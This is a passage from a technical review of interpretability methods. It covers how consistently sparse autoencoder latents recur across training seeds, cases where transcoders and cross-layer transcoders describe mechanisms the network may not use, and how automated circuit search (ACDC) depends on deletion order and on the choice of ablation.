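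The cutoff matters more. Suppose five latents have matches with cosines of 0.97, 0.90, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.20. The overlap is 80% at a cutoff of 0.6, 60% at 0.7 and 40% at 0.8. Some researchers skip the cutoff and report the average cosine, which is 0.69 here.

A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing, because they can write the same direction but fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models by separately ablating a latent and its match from another seed. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Most failures were pairs with low cosines, but in the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs (41%) with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 also failed,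 compared with 21% and 11% of such pairs in the other two settings. The SAEs in the worst setting were by far the densest, with 552 latents active at a time.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In one with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as they compared more runs. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

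The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose with longer training. Other setups give quite different figures. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the Llama result, reports about 53%. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of latents had a match when the SAEs had 512 latents, but only 55% did when they had 32,768. A small SAE may only have room for the most prominent features, which every run finds.

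Many latents without a counterpart are still easy to interpret. One run on Pythia had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. The closest available partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect the first latent existed.

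To study how consistently individual latents reappear across random starts, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. That count divided by 95 estimates the probability that the latent reappears in a new run. They call a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

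Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to spelling. For example, one unstable latent fired on words that start with "wr", while a stable latent fired on "so as to" and similar phrases that express purpose.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by switching off randomly chosen latents of each kind. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-word predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare word would have little effect on them even if it matched a real feature exactly.

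With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell to about 8% and then levelled off. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Whether latents recur therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, not just on how SAEs train.

### One plane, many sets of axes

A latent found in one run can be missing from others even when every run captures the concept it belongs to. Suppose a network represents wind direction as a point on a circle, so the concept spans a plane in activation space. Three latents can cover this plane if they point to 0°, 120° and 240° on the compass. Any wind direction is then a weighted sum of at most two of them, with no negative weights.

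Another run could place its three latents at 60°, 180° and 300° and reconstruct every wind direction just as well. Each latent would be 60° from the nearest one in the first run, a cosine of 0.5, so at a cutoff of 0.7 the two runs would have no latents in common. If all wind directions are equally common, rotating the three latents together changes neither the error nor the sparsity. The plane is a property of the network, but a latent for "wind from 120°" belongs to only one of many ways to divide that plane.

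With twelve evenly spaced latents instead of three, every latent in one run would be within 15° of a latent in the other, so all of them would match. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAEs can represent a curved concept either with a small group of latents that spans it or with many latents that each cover a short stretch.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. Even so, the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

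The pattern was similar in GPT-2, where the unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those the latents barely use, was 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in other SAEs, which suggests that different runs often learn different axes within a shared subspace.

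However, 59–65% of 768 dimensions is about 450 to 500 dimensions, while a plane has only two. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains about 60% of a random direction's squared length anyway. The result is therefore much weaker than finding a few specific planes that every run divides differently. Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that all instability arises this way.

### The effect of the sparsity penalty

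Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. The experiments on GPT-2 agree:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
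| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The wind example shows one way this could happen. Suppose most winds come from the north, at 0°. A TopK SAE with two active latents reconstructs every direction perfectly however we rotate the three latents, so the seed determines the rotation. An L1 penalty grows with total activation, which is 1 for a wind that lies on a latent and 2 for a wind halfway between two latents. It therefore favours a dictionary with a latent pointing north, whatever the seed. The rotation is no longer arbitrary, but it reflects how often the wind blows from the north in the training data, and the network itself may treat all directions alike.

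Among the TopK SAEs, those with fewer active latents (a lower L0) were more stable across random starts. That isn't a good reason to choose a low L0, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix features when L0 is too low, and SAEs trained from different starts can all learn the same mixture.

Findings conflict on whether L1 or TopK SAEs are more consistent across random starts. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent on Pythia-160M. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes the conflict and mentions that different numbers of dead latents may explain it. A latent that never fires learns little, so it may stay close to its random start and have no match in another run. Counting or excluding such latents could change which type looks more stable.

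### Getting the runs to agree

Researchers could make all runs agree by giving them the same seed, but they would learn nothing about the network from that agreement. The agreement between runs of archetypal SAEs is similar. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced these SAEs as a remedy for instability. They require each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. On the image model DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs was about 0.5 for ordinary TopK SAEs and much higher for archetypal ones.

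Brzozowski and Chung traced the improvement to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same dictionary, built by clustering the activations, so the runs agreed perfectly before training. Ordinary TopK SAEs given the same start were more consistent than the archetypal ones. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance between matched latents (1 minus the cosine) was 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.112 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. With random starts for both types, the archetypal runs also converged more slowly. The published agreement is therefore not evidence that separate runs converge on the same features. The archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere, since these tests covered only one layer of one language model and photographs of rabbits.

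Song and colleagues argue that careful training can make SAEs highly consistent even when they start from different random initializations. They tuned their SAEs for agreement between runs, and in the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. About 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model usually judged the descriptions of such pairs to be similar. More common latents were much more consistent, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most common and 0.51 for the rarest.

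They also draw on a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose the SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with at most k active latents, the data are varied enough, and no two different combinations of k latents give the same result. Then every other dictionary that meets these conditions is the same apart from order and scaling. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and the three wind latents break the last condition when k is 2, because adding two of them gives the third with its sign reversed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover concepts that have many equally good sets of axes.

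In simulations by Song and colleagues, TopK SAEs with the right k and number of latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97. With twice as many latents as true features, the match was still 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several latents can be good versions of one feature, and comparing runs then pairs different versions of it. Low agreement between two SAEs therefore doesn't prove that either has missed the true features.

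Runs can also agree with each other more than with the true features. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 features and found that ordinary TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true features. Their ordered SAE is a Matryoshka SAE whose groups grow by one latent at a time, which gives each latent a fixed rank. This raised agreement between runs to 0.66 and agreement with the true features to 0.81.

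In that simulation, ordering helped find the right features, but some features were much more common than others, so there was a true order to recover. When two features are equally common, a ranking rule still has to put one first. On Gemma-2-2b, ordered SAEs were less consistent overall than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, and were more consistent only among roughly the first thousand of 4,096 latents.

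Pooling uses the differences between runs instead of trying to prevent them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages the reconstructions of SAEs with different starting weights, which keeps the latents from every run. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its latents were slightly easier to describe. During this training, some latents became less likely to reappear, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

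A pooled dictionary leaves out many quirks of a single seed, but it keeps any error that appears in most runs. If the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short" in every run, it will probably fail in the pooled SAE too. Choosing latents by how often they reappear could also remove a real but rare feature that was learned in only a few runs.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond SAEs* that part of the problem is the encoder, which has to estimate all the activations in one quick step. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Across 16 simulations with up to 12,288 known features, it recovered nearly all the features, including where ordinary SAEs failed. This is good evidence that ConSDL can find the right features when concepts are separate directions, as they were in the simulations, but it doesn't show how the method handles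 a concept like wind direction.

On four real image and language models, the average matched cosine between ConSDL runs was 0.84, about 2% higher than for the best competing method. Nobody knows the true features of these models. In the simulations, methods whose runs agreed more usually recovered more of the true features (a correlation of 0.90), but Choi and colleagues say that agreement alone doesn't establish that a method has recovered them.

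High similarity between runs calls for caution partly because duplicate latents can inflate it. If each dictionary contains several copies of the same latents, those copies are easy to match across runs. ConSDL penalises similar latents that fire together. On the image model CLIP, a version without this penalty had 5,564 duplicates among its 12,288 latents and an average matched cosine of 0.85. The full method had one duplicate and an average of 0.78.

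## Transcoders: when a sparsity penalty prefers a different mechanism

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the next layer transforms them. To study that computation, researchers use transcoders, which read a layer's input and predict its output. In Olah's view, an SAE with interpretable latents that account for the activations is a valid description of what they contain, even if it is awkward to use for anything else. But a transcoder also implies an explanation of how the layer works, which can be wrong even when the predicted outputs are accurate.

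### Replacing a layer

These layers are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of a language model that process each token separately with thousands of neurons. An SAE latent usually involves many neurons, so its effect on a latent after the MLP depends on what else is in the input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, but couldn't conclude that it does so in others.

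Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by replacing the MLP with a wider, sparser layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and z holds the activations of the latents. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus an L1 penalty on z. The direct effect of latent i on latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

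(activation of i) × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

The second factor is the same for every input, so researchers can read the connections between latents from the weights. But these connections are in the transcoder, and they describe the network only if the two work alike.

Olah points out that transcoders have some protection against a mismatch because each one replaces only one layer and has to produce that layer's actual output. By analogy, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Olah's toy model shows that a mismatch can still occur.

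### A memorised example

The layer in the toy model computes the absolute value of each input:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In most training inputs, only some entries are nonzero, and these are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the two ReLU terms for each dimension. Olah then added many copies of the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) to the training data.

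The true mechanism needs three active latents on p, one for each nonzero dimension. A single latent could do the same job:

m = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), added to y1, y2 and y3

On p, m is 1 and all three outputs are correct. If at most two of the three dimensions are active, m is 0, so it rarely interferes with other inputs. The three ordinary latents have to be 0 on p. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) could replace ReLU(x1). It is 0 on p and still correct when x1 is positive and the other two are 0, but it is wrong on some other inputs, such as those where x2 is negative and the other two are 0.

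Memorising p therefore saves two active latents on p and adds some error elsewhere. Suppose p makes up a fraction r of the training inputs, each active latent costs λ, and memorising adds an average cost E on the other inputs. Memorising lowers the total loss when

2·λ·r > (1 − r)·E

When r is small, whether memorising latents form depends almost entirely on the product of the sparsity penalty λ and the repetition r, so half as much repetition needs about twice the penalty. Olah varied both settings and found this pattern. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder had a latent for p, and the latents for p's three dimensions had rotated so that they didn't fire on it.

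The layer does nothing special with p, so anyone who read the transcoder as an explanation of the layer would wrongly report that the layer has memorized p. The same could happen with a language model, since many passages in its training text recur word for word.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes in p. A small increase in x2 raises only y2 in the layer, but it raises y1, y2 and y3 together in the memorising latent. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. For the first three dimensions at p, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while all nine entries of the memorising latent's Jacobian are one.

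Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices, which is 6 in this example. Computing full Jacobians would take a great deal of compute for a large model, so the method compares their effects on random directions, which gives the same penalty on average.

In the toy model, this removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three dimensions stayed slightly rotated. A transcoder could also get the right slopes from barely active latents with large weights, which add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah's penalty uses a tanh function, which levels off as activation grows and so comes close to counting active latents. This makes keeping activations small less effective at lowering the penalty.

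In a language model, matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the true Jacobian will contain one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones for the rest. Olah considers the weak components a by-product of superposition that a transcoder shouldn't copy. How closely to match the Jacobian is therefore another setting that someone has to choose and that affects the explanation. Olah describes all these results as preliminary and asks readers to treat them with low confidence.

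Transcoders trained without this remedy match real Jacobians poorly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of it came from "neuron features", latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. The other latents together reached only about 0.05. Some of the shortfall could be the blur that Olah expects from superposition, and Jacobians don't show how a layer responds to large changes.

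The latents that didn't match a neuron also depended more on the random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed. About half to three quarters of the latents that recurred in both transcoders were neuron features, depending on dictionary size. With a million latents, only about 22,000 recurred. Many of the latents that didn't recur had stayed close to their random starting directions.

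They then initialized the encoders at neuron directions instead. This raised the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron (a cosine above 0.5) from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Initialization can therefore select between very different dictionaries that fit about equally well. The resemblance is partly built in, so it isn't evidence that the new latents are more faithful.

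### Transcoders that write to many layers

The transcoders so far are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which write only to the output of the layer they read. Language models often keep strengthening the same feature over several layers, and PLTs represent this as a long chain of near-identical latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to shorten these chains. A CLT latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

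ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ)·a(k)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's prediction of layer ℓ's output, and a(k) holds the activations of the latents that read layer k.

Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding back the reconstruction errors and keeping the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The corrected model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

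An attribution graph shows how this corrected model processes one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the candidate next tokens, and each edge gives one node's direct contribution to another. Researchers usually prune the graph to its most influential nodes before reading it.

The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT merged into latents at layer 1. But the PLT graph also contained Copenhagen latents that activated a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues note that the CLT is unfaithful here if the interaction also happens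 in the original model.

The error terms make the outputs match exactly whatever the latents do, so the match can't settle this question. Ameisen and colleagues instead changed some activations in both models and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

### Two steps become one

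Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested CLTs on a network whose mechanism they knew. They set its weights by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two layers, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

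i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so i is 1 only in that case.

A CLT with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents ever fired. Its eight live latents, all in the first layer, acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. PLTs also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but they kept the second step. The second-layer PLT read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the whole expression was true.

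An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the network has e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. If we set e to 0 between the layers, the network's i drops to 0. The CLT's i stays at 1 because a first-layer latent has already supplied it.

Some readers of the study doubted that the toy model shows a real problem. One pointed out that a single layer could compute the same function faithfully. Another cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that this network has two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to reveal them. They agreed that new inputs would be a useful test, but argued that a CLT could match the network's answers on every input and still be unfaithful. The intervention on e partly addresses the second reader's concern, because the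 CLT then makes a wrong prediction on one of the original inputs. Such errors matter to anyone using the circuit to decide which part of a network to edit.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

On an input that makes the expression true, three neurons fire in the network, one for each XOR and one for the AND. The CLT needs only one latent. The usual CLT penalty favours this kind of saving because of the way it charges for writing to several layers. For each latent, the penalty is

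λ·tanh(c·‖w‖·a)

where a is the latent's activation, c is a constant, and w is the concatenation of its decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to.

Suppose a latent with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers. The length of w is √(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N. If N separate latents each write to one layer instead, each latent's w has length 1, and the lengths sum to N. The table compares the penalties without and with the tanh, for λ = 1 and c = 1.

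| Layers written to | One latent | Separate latents | One latent, with tanh | Separate latents, with tanh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 12.19 |

The tanh widens the gap because it caps the penalty on any single latent at 1. A TopK limit counts active latents, so a latent counts once no matter how many layers it writes to.

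The shortcut's one-step table can need many more latents than a two-step circuit, but the penalty applies only to active latents. If we join k XORs with AND, 2^k combinations of inputs make the expression true, so the table needs four latents for two XORs and 1,024 for ten. Just one of the 1,024 would fire at a time, so the size of the dictionary limits the table, rather than the penalty. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be infeasible for much of what a language model does, but a table for a short, common phrase could still fit.

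### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same bias in GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of PLTs, both with 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers across layers, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect how the model's activations are arranged.

Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2b, using a public CLT and public PLTs. All layers contributed about equally to the predicted token in the PLT graphs, while nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs. Different groups had trained these transcoders, which may explain part of the difference. A faithful CLT would also shift some contributions to early layers, because CLTs are designed to merge repeated features. The researchers call this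 evidence indirect.

In a larger model, the pattern is less extreme. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B that could divide 360 active latents freely among 36 layers. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, and layer 16 received the most latents, about 14. But layer 3 received almost as many, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Like Lange and colleagues, they attribute the surplus in the early layers to latents being able to write to later layers with little effect on sparsity.

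The replacement score, the usual score for attribution graphs, would not reveal the shortcut. It measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through latents without going through error terms. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLTs generally score higher than PLTs at the same sparsity in GPT-2. But the lookup table for the Boolean network has no reconstruction error, so it would get a perfect score, and someone choosing transcoders by this score would have no reason to reject it.

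### Two explanations of a software licence

The MIT licence, a standard text included in much software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues examined why Gemma-2-2b predicts "sell" after "and/or", and found different explanations with the two kinds of transcoder.

In the PLT graph, one group of latents promotes words related to selling and another promotes present-tense verbs. Together they make "sell" almost certain. The verb latents receive input from the earlier verbs in the list. The selling latents receive input from latents for "and/or" and for software licences, as well as directly from words in the MIT text. This suggests that the model uses general grammar plus a small correction from memory.

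The CLT graph also contains latents that promote words related to selling, but these connect mostly to latents in the first two layers, which identify particular tokens or fire on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense verb latents. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence.

They checked that the verb latents weren't specific to the MIT licence. The latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence and had a similar effect on a licence they had made up.

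These tests show that the verb latents track something general and that their directions can affect the verb's form, but not how much the model normally relies on them. In the earlier example from Pythia, swaps along one direction changed the verb even though the model didn't follow the grammar rule that the swaps seemed to confirm. Lange and colleagues say the true mechanism is unknown, so the CLT's memorisation account could be correct and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs.

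The reader who pointed out that a single layer could compute the Boolean function also thought the licence case might show only that this CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange and colleagues replied that their theory predicts such omissions and that they were working on more cases. A single example can't show whether the omissions are systematic, but the imbalance in GPT-2 gives some independent reason to suspect that they are.

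Addition is a similar case. Lindsey and colleagues describe separate evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs of the same task contain lookup-table latents for particular combinations of inputs. But transcoders don't always lose the periodic structure. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found PLT latents with the same periodic patterns as the neurons that perform addition. Removing the contributions of 87 such latents lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

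### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is a penalty that sums the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of their concatenation. A latent that writes to N layers would then incur the same penalty as N separate latents. They had not trained a cross-layer transcoder this way.

They also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, a model with 80 layers would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of more than 3,000, so training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent long jumps, but a latent could still skip a step within its range. A feature that really persists for 20 layers would also need several latents. Another option is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers, but this might produce spurious latents for a layer that does very little. They also propose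 rewarding latents whose activations track those of real neurons.

The only reported trial of the summed lengths appears to be an informal one by a commenter, who used them in CLTs for Qwen 3. The commenter saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers, but the decoder lengths varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

The tanh may be part of the reason. For a latent that writes to 16 layers, the original penalty is tanh(4) and the summed version is tanh(16), both almost exactly 1. Sixteen separate latents still have a total penalty of 12.19. Removing the single latent's advantage would require applying the tanh to each layer's decoder vector separately and then adding the results, or using a c so small that the tanh never levels off.

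Zhuo and colleagues' CLT doesn't test the proposal, because it has no sparsity penalty. It ranks latents by activation times the length of the concatenated decoder vector and keeps the highest. This ranking favours latents that write to many layers. A latent that writes equally strongly to 16 layers scores four times as high as one that writes to a single layer with the same activation and per-layer strength.

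Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron in the layer it read (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers compute together might not resemble a single neuron either. To tell these cases apart, Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, and fail if the later layer needs the earlier one's result.

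## Circuits found by pruning and automated search

Researchers can delete the components of a network that a behaviour doesn't need and report the rest as a circuit. This method keeps the network's own components, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the network. For a tiny XOR network, a computer can list every circuit that works. The language model GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, so the number of possible circuits has more than 9,000 digits. Researchers can search only a tiny fraction of them, and their search method helps determine which circuit they report.

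### Deleting connections one at a time

The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so it is connected to every component in the layers above.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates a search researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC needs prompts that elicit the behaviour and corrupted versions that don't. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the corrupted version doesn't rule out low numbers. ACDC deletes a connection by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt.

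ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries the incoming connections one at a time. It permanently deletes connection e from the current circuit H if

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

Here D is the KL divergence between the full network's output probabilities and the circuit's, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In one run on the war sentences, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which had also been found in earlier manual work.

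The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, but not the total damage. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC with a threshold of about 0.00025 on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The final circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold.

ACDC never restores a deleted connection, so the order in which it tests connections can affect the result. Within each layer, Conmy and colleagues usually tried higher-numbered heads first, which is an arbitrary order because the numbers are only labels. For a small model that continues repeated sequences, they tried lower-numbered heads first because that gave better circuits.

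### When either of two connections is enough

Suppose two connections carry signals x and y, each 0 or 1, and the network computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The output is 1 if either signal is 1. On the prompt we study, both are 1, and deleting a connection sets its signal to 0.

Suppose either of two connections, x or y, is enough to keep a network's output at 1. If ACDC tries deleting x first, the output stays at 1 because y is still there, so it removes x. Deleting y would now lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps y. The reported circuit contains only y, which makes y look essential and x irrelevant. Trying y first gives the opposite result. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with this structure, and ACDC kept only one of the two connections.

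Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly on this prompt. But the "essential" connection is essential only in the pruned network. If we delete it from the full network, the output stays at 1, because the full network still has the other connection.

The order can also change the size of the circuit. Suppose the output is 1 if a is on, or if b and c are both on, and all three start on. If ACDC tries removing a first, it deletes a and has to keep both b and c. If it tries removing b or c first, it keeps only a. Depending on the order, a researcher would report either a single direct route or a mechanism that combines two signals.

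Searching in the other direction finds both x and y. If we start with every connection corrupted and restore one at a time, restoring either x or y brings the output back to 1. But this search misses two signals that the network needs together, because restoring either one alone doesn't change the output. Starting from the full network does find them, since deleting either one changes the output.

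This kind of redundancy occurs in language models as well as toy networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which backup attention heads contributed more after researchers switched off an important head.

### What replaces the deleted parts

A researcher also has to decide what should replace the signal from a deleted component or connection. Common choices are zero, the average signal over many prompts, and the signal from a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of circuits and related mechanisms and found that no two used exactly the same procedure.

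They tested how much such choices matter on a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming who receives something, as in the sentence about Juana and Kristi. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the right answer is "Mary". An earlier team had found the circuit in GPT-2 small by hand and scored it with

score = (circuit's logit for Mary − its logit for John) / (the same difference in the full model)

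A logit is the raw number a model assigns to a possible next token. Researchers call this score faithfulness, but it measures fidelity.

The original team reported a score of 87% after replacing the outputs of whole components with averages and treating each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues deleted individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Using signals from corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ignoring token positions.

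The circuit's score also depended on whether researchers averaged the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit. On a few prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero.

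Some of these choices change what the circuit explains. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every IOI sentence, and the rest of the network uses that output to predict that a name comes next. Its average is also 5, as is its output on a corrupted sentence with other names. Replacing its output with either value changes nothing, so a search deletes the component. Setting the output to zero removes the information, so the search keeps the component. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision can be taken for granted.

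Miller and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program to compute the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of the transformer's connections matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same in a corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but searched with corrupted prompts, so their searches missed it. Once Miller and colleagues matched the definition of the correct circuit to the type of ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

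Two researchers who use different ablation methods can report different circuits and both be right, if each states which method they used. A reader who sees only the two diagrams would think the researchers disagree about the network.

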